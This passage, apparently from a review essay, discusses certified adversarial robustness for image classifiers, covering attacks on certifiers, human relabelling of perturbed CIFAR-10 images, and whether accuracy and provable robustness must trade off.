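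The claim that proofs end the contest between attackers and defenders is correct for changes within the perturbation set. If the true label is the same throughout that set, no attack within it, known or future, can push accuracy below the certified figure.

An attacker can still target the certifier itself. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) did this by exploiting programming mistakes and rounding in an existing one. Mangal and colleagues note that if a system rejects every input it can't certify, an attacker can also alter inputs so that they fail the check, making the system less useful without ever causing a wrong answer.

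The condition about true labels is harder to satisfy than it looks. Mangal and colleagues support it with evidence that differently labelled images in standard datasets lie at least 2ε apart, so their norm balls don't overlap. This means there is a labelling rule that is constant within every ball, but people may not label pictures by that rule. A picture halfway between a cat and a dog may look like neither, even if no picture in the dataset is close to it.

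Bartoldson and colleagues found such pictures when they asked people to label attacked CIFAR-10 images. After changes of up to 8/255, about 7% of the test set no longer fitted its labels. A network with 100% certified accuracy at that radius would have to keep its original answers on those images, even where people no longer agreed with them. The critics are therefore right about these small pictures at this radius. The finding doesn't extend to much smaller radii, such as 2/255, or to larger photographs, where people would have to repeat the test.

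Mangal and colleagues also argue that accuracy, robustness and provability need not conflict. They cite a proof that, for any data whose classes are far enough apart, some function classifies everything correctly and has a constant maximum rate of change. A Lipschitz certificate for that function gives the exact distance to the nearest error, so it does not understate the function's robustness. They reject earlier proofs of an unavoidable trade-off because those proofs use data whose classes overlap. The same objection applies to the proof about shifted pictures, because its strong clue follows a bell curve for each class and the two curves overlap.

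A function can exist without anyone knowing how to train a network to compute it, and Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that computing this one may take a much larger network. Later results partly support them at small Euclidean radii. LipNeXt, which limits the rate of change of the network's output as they recommended, certifies most CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 36/255 and keeps clean accuracy above 90%. But the best interval-trained networks at a maximum change of 8/255 still misclassify almost half of unaltered images, so the trade-off remains large in practice for that perturbation set.

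The evidence is least settled on the wider benefits of norm-ball robustness. Mangal and colleagues cite studies that link it to better transfer learning (reusing a network for a new task), decisions that are easier to interpret, and robustness against other kinds of change. The last benefit depends on the kind of change. In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, the network trained on Euclidean changes kept almost half its clean accuracy when the colours shifted and nearly none when the picture warped.
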